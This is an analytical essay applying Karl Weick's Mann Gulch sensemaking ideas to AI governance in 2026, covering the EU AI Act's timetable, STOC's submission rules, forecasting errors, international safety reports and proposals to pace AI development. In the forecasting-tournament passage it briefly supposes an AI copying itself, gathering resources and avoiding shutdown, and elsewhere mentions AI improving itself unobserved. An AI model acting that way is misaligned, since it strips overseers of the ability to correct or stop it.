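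The two camps have also moved closer. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". They still think people and organisations will set the pace, and they describe existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long that reform can take.

### Lateness: the EU's AI Act

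The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, five years and three months later. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, about 53 years' worth of technological change would occur in that time.

| Date | The AI Act | The models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | OpenAI's best language model is GPT-3, from May 2020 |
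| December 2022 | The member states agree their version | ChatGPT is six days old |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adds duties for makers of foundation models | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | Negotiators settle the rules for general-purpose models | Google announces Gemini the same week |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI releases o1, its first "thinking" model, six weeks later |
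| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI has just confirmed the Hugging Face break-in |

The law deliberately left a year between the last two dates in which companies had duties but the Commission could not enforce them, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can now demand technical documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct faults. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

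Other parts of the law will take longer. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, more than seven years after the AI Act was proposed. National governments are also behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

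Critics can fairly call the Act late, partly because of delays that lawmakers chose. They are only partly right that its categories failed, since negotiators added general-purpose models before they finished the text. Nothing in this timetable suggests the negotiators had lost the ability to form new categories.

A better reason to worry is how little the Commission could find out for itself. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. An institution that depends on the firms it regulates for news of their accidents has a weak means of sensemaking, even if its staff know exactly what to ask. The powers of August 2026 address this, and the Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on the models, and for confidential reports from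 whistleblowers. It is less certain whether the Commission can handle the information it receives. The unit that evaluates models is small compared with the companies it has to examine (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### A failed category: the STOC conference

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science. Its committee used to be able to assume that anyone who had proved a hard new theorem understood it, and so could explain it to an audience and say why it mattered. This made "author" a useful category, since it covered both writing a paper and understanding it.

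STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI tools let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee feared a flood of submissions, a fall in quality, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own work. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers just after the deadline of 2 November 2026.

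By then the committee had changed its rules. No one may author more than five papers. Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must say how. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which one of its human authors explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

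The committee clearly kept its means of sensemaking. Its 99 members argued at length, considered many other policies and voted, and the conference's steering committee approved the result. The members could say which old assumption had failed and why. They described the new rules as experiments they planned to learn from, and their forecast of the flood was nearly right. In terms of Weick's loop, they responded to a loss of meaning by adding structure.

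The new category has its own weaknesses. A person can rehearse an explanation of a proof that an AI system wrote, and a nervous speaker may explain a theorem badly despite understanding it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so many authors may never be checked. Nobody will know how well the rules worked until the committee makes its decisions, due on 1 February 2027.

Collapse is easier to picture at the conference than in Brussels. The 1,665 papers come to about 17 per committee member, and more if several people read each paper. If reviewers could no longer tell which proofs were correct or which results mattered, and disagreed about whose opinion to trust, the conference would no longer have a way to judge research. That would be close to a real cosmology episode. The committee is trying to prevent this, partly by letting reviewers use AI to check proofs and earlier work while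 expecting them to make the judgements themselves.

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, drew the line elsewhere. It banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may use AI to create content for the 2027 conference if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. FAccT thus dropped its rule about who wrote the text but still holds authors responsible for it. The two conferences replaced the same failed category with different rules, which suggests that people are still trying things out.

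### Why forecasters kept expecting too little

Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, shows the same kind of failure in people's expectations. AI experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it even more, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what the leaders promised within six months usually came within six to eighteen months.

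Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the score had reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI passed that mark in April.

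Errors caused only by bad luck should fall on both sides of the truth, so when most of them fall on the same side, the more likely cause is a fault in people's frame, or how they think about the subject. Todd identifies two such faults in his own forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his estimate halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace did not last. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks tiny, but Todd came to see it as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because each is a doubling. Anyone who expects the next step to add only two more points will guess too low.

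The pattern is somewhat less striking than the number of missed forecasts suggests. The forecasts were not independent, since the faster trend after 2024 could make dozens of them wrong at once. Many also concerned tests with clear right answers, where AI improves fastest. Some people instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, in which AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

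Even a badly biased frame differs from a collapse, because forecasters who write down their predictions can find and correct their errors. Todd says he had corrected his errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The men at Mann Gulch did not have such a record or the time to consult one.

Forecasters could still lose this ability, because it depends on having something to measure. A test on which AI already scores 94 percent can show little further progress, and once AI passes every test people know how to mark, a forecaster could be wrong for years without finding out. Kapoor and colleagues' trials, in which experts judge long, messy pieces of work, are one attempt to keep a usable measure, but they are slower to run and leave more room for disagreement about the result.

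## How to rebuild a coordinated response

A conference committee or a group of forecasters can correct its mistakes while it still has records, colleagues and an agreed way to decide. Weick also asked what people can fall back on once those are gone, and in the second half of his Mann Gulch article he proposed four sources of resilience: improvisation, virtual role systems, an attitude of wisdom and respectful interaction.

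### Weick's four sources of resilience

Improvisation means making a new response from the materials and knowledge at hand. Weick thought it remarkable that Dodge improvised, because people under pressure usually return to their most practised habits, which for the crew meant running. Dodge had been with the Forest Service longer than any of his men, and his escape fire combined two things he already knew, that fire needs fuel and that a firefighter should choose where the fire meets him. Weick believed that organisations could encourage this skill. He contrasted the Forest Service, which relied on dispatchers and rules, with Park Service firefighters at the Grand Canyon, who could usually decide for themselves when to go to a fire.

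In a virtual role system, each member of a group keeps in mind everyone's roles and how they fit together. A smokejumper who could imagine being the foreman might have taken over a vacant role, or at least guessed why Dodge was lighting the grass.

Weick took the attitude of wisdom from psychologist John Meacham, who described it as knowing things without too much confidence or too much caution. Either extreme ends curiosity, since overconfident people think they already know and overcautious people fear learning more will add to their doubts. Weick's example was the Naskapi hunters of Labrador, who heated caribou shoulder blades until they cracked and then hunted where the cracks pointed. In Weick's interpretation, following the cracks kept the hunters from going back to wherever they had last succeeded, but an experienced reader of the bones still used some of his own knowledge to interpret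 them.

Weick borrowed three maxims for respectful interaction from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who had derived them from Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. In those experiments, people often went along with a group's plainly wrong answer.

- Trust: take other people's reports seriously enough to believe them and act on them.
- Honesty: report what you see, so that others can use it.
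- Self-respect: value your own perceptions, and try to fit them together with other people's without belittling either.

The maxims restrain one another. Asch's conformists trusted the group but deprived it of the one accurate report it could have had.

Weick argued that a group can stabilise itself if its members pay more attention to their ties with one another as they understand less of what is happening. The crew at Mann Gulch broke up because their ties weakened as they lost understanding, which left them understanding even less. Weick also thought a group could recover if members who noticed it falling apart tried harder to work out what was happening, then rebuilt the group around what they had understood.

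Reversing both links would not help, although Weick did not discuss that case. Less structure would then bring more private meaning, which would reduce structure further. People would each end up with a confident theory but no common organisation.

### Evidence from fires and cockpits

Weick did not test the remedies he proposed, but a later fire offers a partial test, because the crew had much of what Dodge's men lacked. On 30 June 2013, 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a firefighting crew from Prescott, Arizona, died at Yarnell Hill. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway compared the official accident report and several books about the fire with Weick's account of Mann Gulch. The hotshots were fully trained and knew one another well. They left burnt ground, where the fire had nothing left to burn, for a ranch they also considered safe.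 A ridge hid the flames, which caught them about a quarter of a mile from the ranch.

Few people outside the hotshot crew knew where it was going. Hundreds of firefighters shared seven radio channels and sent short, vague messages. For the last half hour, the command post had almost no direct information about the hotshots. An air tanker carrying 11,400 gallons of suppressant circled overhead, but its crew did not know where the men were or whether they needed help.

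Parrish and colleagues explain the disaster with what they call a trigger trap. Each unexpected change makes people start interpreting the situation again, and if changes come fast enough, they never finish. At 2.02 p.m. a forecast warned of winds of 35 to 45 miles an hour, which did not arrive. At 3.26 another predicted winds of 40 to 50. The wind shifted at about 3.50, and the hotshots may have thought this was the predicted event, which actually reached their end of the fire at 4.30.

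Nobody can confirm what the 19 men thought. The researchers interviewed no one and studied a single disaster, without comparing it to fires where crews received similar forecasts and survived. Even so, the case counts against a simple reading of Weick. Close ties within the crew did not save it, because communication broke down between the crew and everyone else. Ministries and AI laboratories could repeat that failure if each had close ties among its own staff but told outsiders little.

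Research on airline crews suggests how to build the wider ties. Robert Ginnett, whose work Weick summarises, studied captains identified as excellent team leaders by check airmen, the pilots who assess other pilots. These captains spent more time building the team when it first met than less expert captains did, but their briefings weren't longer. They talked less, listened more, and treated flight attendants, gate staff and air traffic controllers as part of the crew. One told his colleagues that the airline assigned cockpit seats by seniority, not competence, so he would be glad to hear about anything they noticed.

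The opposite happened at Tenerife in 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway. According to Weick, the KLM copilot suspected that the other aircraft was still in the way but did not say so. Linguists who examined the conversations from Tenerife and a later crash in Washington found that the copilots had softened their requests and suggestions. Captains were less likely to act on a concern that a junior colleague phrased as a question or hint.

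The findings suggest that trust has to exist before the emergency. Dodge's crew hardly knew him, and he had only 16 minutes to earn their trust. The findings don't show that training in plain speech prevents crashes, and the check airmen may simply have preferred a certain style.

### A shared account of AI

Governments have tried to prepare something like the captain's briefing for AI. The states that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific assessment, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is its second edition. More than 100 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, among them China and the EU. The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed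 to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The contributors disagree about a great deal. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but two of the other writers came from Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Together they say that a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible before 2030. This is close to Weick's attitude of wisdom, and it means officials with different expectations can cite the same text.

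However, it has no power over anyone who declines to use it. The United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, did not back the 2026 edition. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such rules. The US and China had also just opened talks on AI safety, so the US government was still willing to discuss the subject, though not within this framework.

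The text also ages quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to Todd, AI was completing three-hour tasks four times out of five in April. The two measures may not be exactly comparable, but an official who relied on the February figure all year would have been badly out of date.

A more serious danger is that people who share a frame also share its errors. The label "10:00 fire" helped a crew know what tools and pace to expect, but it also led them to find the sight of their foreman eating supper reassuring. Maclean observed that a service which puts out fires while they are small learns little about large ones. The 2026 assessment covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition included.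 The narrower scope had a sensible reason, since a UN panel was due to cover broader ground. But experts who study a fixed list of dangers may become very good at spotting those and slow to notice others. One sign of failure would be officials treating a serious harm as minor because it fits none of the assessment's headings.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* followed on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time evidence is clear. This resembles the evidence dilemma, but the two findings are not wholly independent, because Bengio also helped to present the UN findings. The panel's work informed a meeting of UN member states in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists that meeting among several large gatherings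 within roughly six weeks. If each bloc comes to rely on its own assessment and summit, the blocs will not share a frame for understanding AI advances.

All such assessments assume that readers recognise some common authorities. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (August 2026), Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan argue that AI itself may weaken that assumption. They define philosophical vertigo as a loosening of the ordinary criteria by which people judge what is real and whom to believe, and trace it to two causes that reinforce each other. Public talk about AI makes once-strange ideas seem worth considering, even to people who never use a chatbot. Long private conversations with a chatbot may then change how a person weighs evidence, which matters more than any single belief they adopt.

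The worst outcome they foresee is "atomisation", in which each person and their AI systems form a tiny community with its own standards of truth. This resembles Weick's loop with both links reversed. It also comes closer to meeting the third test of a cosmology episode than anything governments did in 2023, because it would damage people's means of judging.

So far the evidence is suggestive at best. Pollak and colleagues rely on clinical reports of people who developed delusions while using chatbots, on online groups that believe in a spiritual awakening of AI, and on polls in which about 10 percent of adults think AI is already conscious. They treat the delusions as the visible extreme of a much wider change, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary users' standards of evidence are drifting apart. A slow drift would also not be sudden enough to count as a cosmology episode. The paper discloses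 that Shanahan works for Google's parent company and that Pollak and Morrin have received OpenAI grants for research on psychological harm from AI.

One proposed remedy is "philosophical corrigibility", or being clear about what would change one's mind while still acting on one's beliefs. Its proponents would teach it as a civic skill. It overlaps with Weick's attitude of wisdom. Surveys might be able to measure its failure by asking people on opposite sides of a dispute to name a source they would both accept, and tracking whether fewer can do so each year.

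### Improvised orders in the United States

The American government improvised its response in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were available again on 1 July.

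In *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) attribute the order to national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities. They add that the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first so that officials could assess it, and that OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

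Officials improvised, in Weick's sense, by applying an export-control tool to a new problem. They acted within weeks and the companies complied, whereas the EU needed more than five years to reach enforcement.

Compliance by two companies is a smaller achievement than coordination, though. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which leaves a developer that has not yet received an order with little idea what would prompt one. In Weick's terms, the developer cannot mentally take on the regulator's role, so it can't prepare for a decision or adjust its plans before officials call. Dodge's men had the same trouble with the escape fire. Unlike Dodge, a government can enforce its orders, but it cannot force everyone else to anticipate the next one.

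The government could publish who decides, what kind of ability concerns it, how long a restriction lasts and how a company can contest it, without describing any vulnerabilities. Officials can fairly say that publishing exactly what a model can break into might help attackers, and that careful rules are hard to write in an emergency. But by November the government had had almost five months to publish this basic information.

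In research that Parrish and colleagues cite, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts concluded that a fire department stayed reliable in volatile conditions partly because it supported improvisation within limits. People can adjust to a colleague's improvisation more easily when they know its limits.

Hidden limits also pose a risk to allies. Washington had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that it dropped the request in October. The institute also supplies much of the secretariat for the international assessment, so the request could have unintentionally weakened the best shared account of AI that governments have. If officials keep treating similar models differently, and every release needs a new private negotiation,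 they will still be improvising instead of following a system.

### Disagreement among people who trust each other

Respectful interaction has been tested more directly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

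Neither side moved much towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, because the participants had plenty of both. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent test showing that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off, but they expected even that to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 32 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

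The sample was only twenty-two people, and persuading them was a hard test because they were chosen for their strong disagreement. Campbell's maxims also require people to take in each other's reports, not to agree, and by the end the participants knew that they differed mainly over timing. Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, found that about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

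People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on what to expect. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) is a joint statement by two people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and three who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. They still disagree about whether AI will radically transform the world within a decade, but they agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also favour openness from developers, independent audits, governments that can track the industry, and safeguards against AI improving itself unobserved.

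Weick warned about this kind of agreement. He borrowed the term "nondisclosive intimacy" for relationships, like those among the smokejumpers, in which people coordinate their actions without aligning their thinking. He thought such relationships were enough only while the task and surroundings stayed stable. The joint statement would be tested when its signatories had to judge a particular case, such as whether a government should stop a training run that one side considered an emergency and the other an ordinary product. If they could no longer agree even on which facts to check, their earlier agreement would have been mostly about wording.

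Candour is harder between an employer and an employee. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

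Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect information and still enforce its rules in a way that discourages other employees from speaking up. Campbell's maxim of honesty requires a channel through which outsiders hear unwelcome findings, though it does not entitle employees to disclose any information to anyone they choose. The internal evidence that would settle why OpenAI acted is not public. If the remaining staff begin to soften their warnings, as the copilots did, or outside evaluators learn of problems later than before, the dismissals will have damaged candour even if they were justified.

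### Slowing the change itself

These remedies are all meant to make people steadier. The alternative is to slow the AI advances that disorient them. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out a more detailed plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

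Such a wait would help testers more than legislators. It is two or three times as long as the 30 days in the American framework, but the EU's AI Act took years. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would do this by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Parliaments could do a great deal in those 14 years, but governments would have to hold rivals to the agreement throughout.

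Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that regulated companies shape to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading laboratory can afford evaluators and paperwork that might ruin a smaller rival. Amodei's defenders can point out that the plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training. They can also point out that competitors, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had supported his earlier call for a slowdown, but this doesn't answer Sacks, since established companies often benefit from the same rules. It would be more revealing to know who chooses the evaluators, how large a developer must be before the duties apply, and whether the government ever says no to the companies that asked for the law.

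Pacing has another difficulty that Sacks's objection does not address. It depends on laboratories and governments trusting one another's reports enough to hold back together, so it requires much of the coordination it is supposed to protect. It would have to come early, like a captain's briefing. Pacing would be failing if developers publicly observed the waiting periods but moved the work to places or methods the rules did not cover, or if the 90 days regularly passed without changing anyone's decision.
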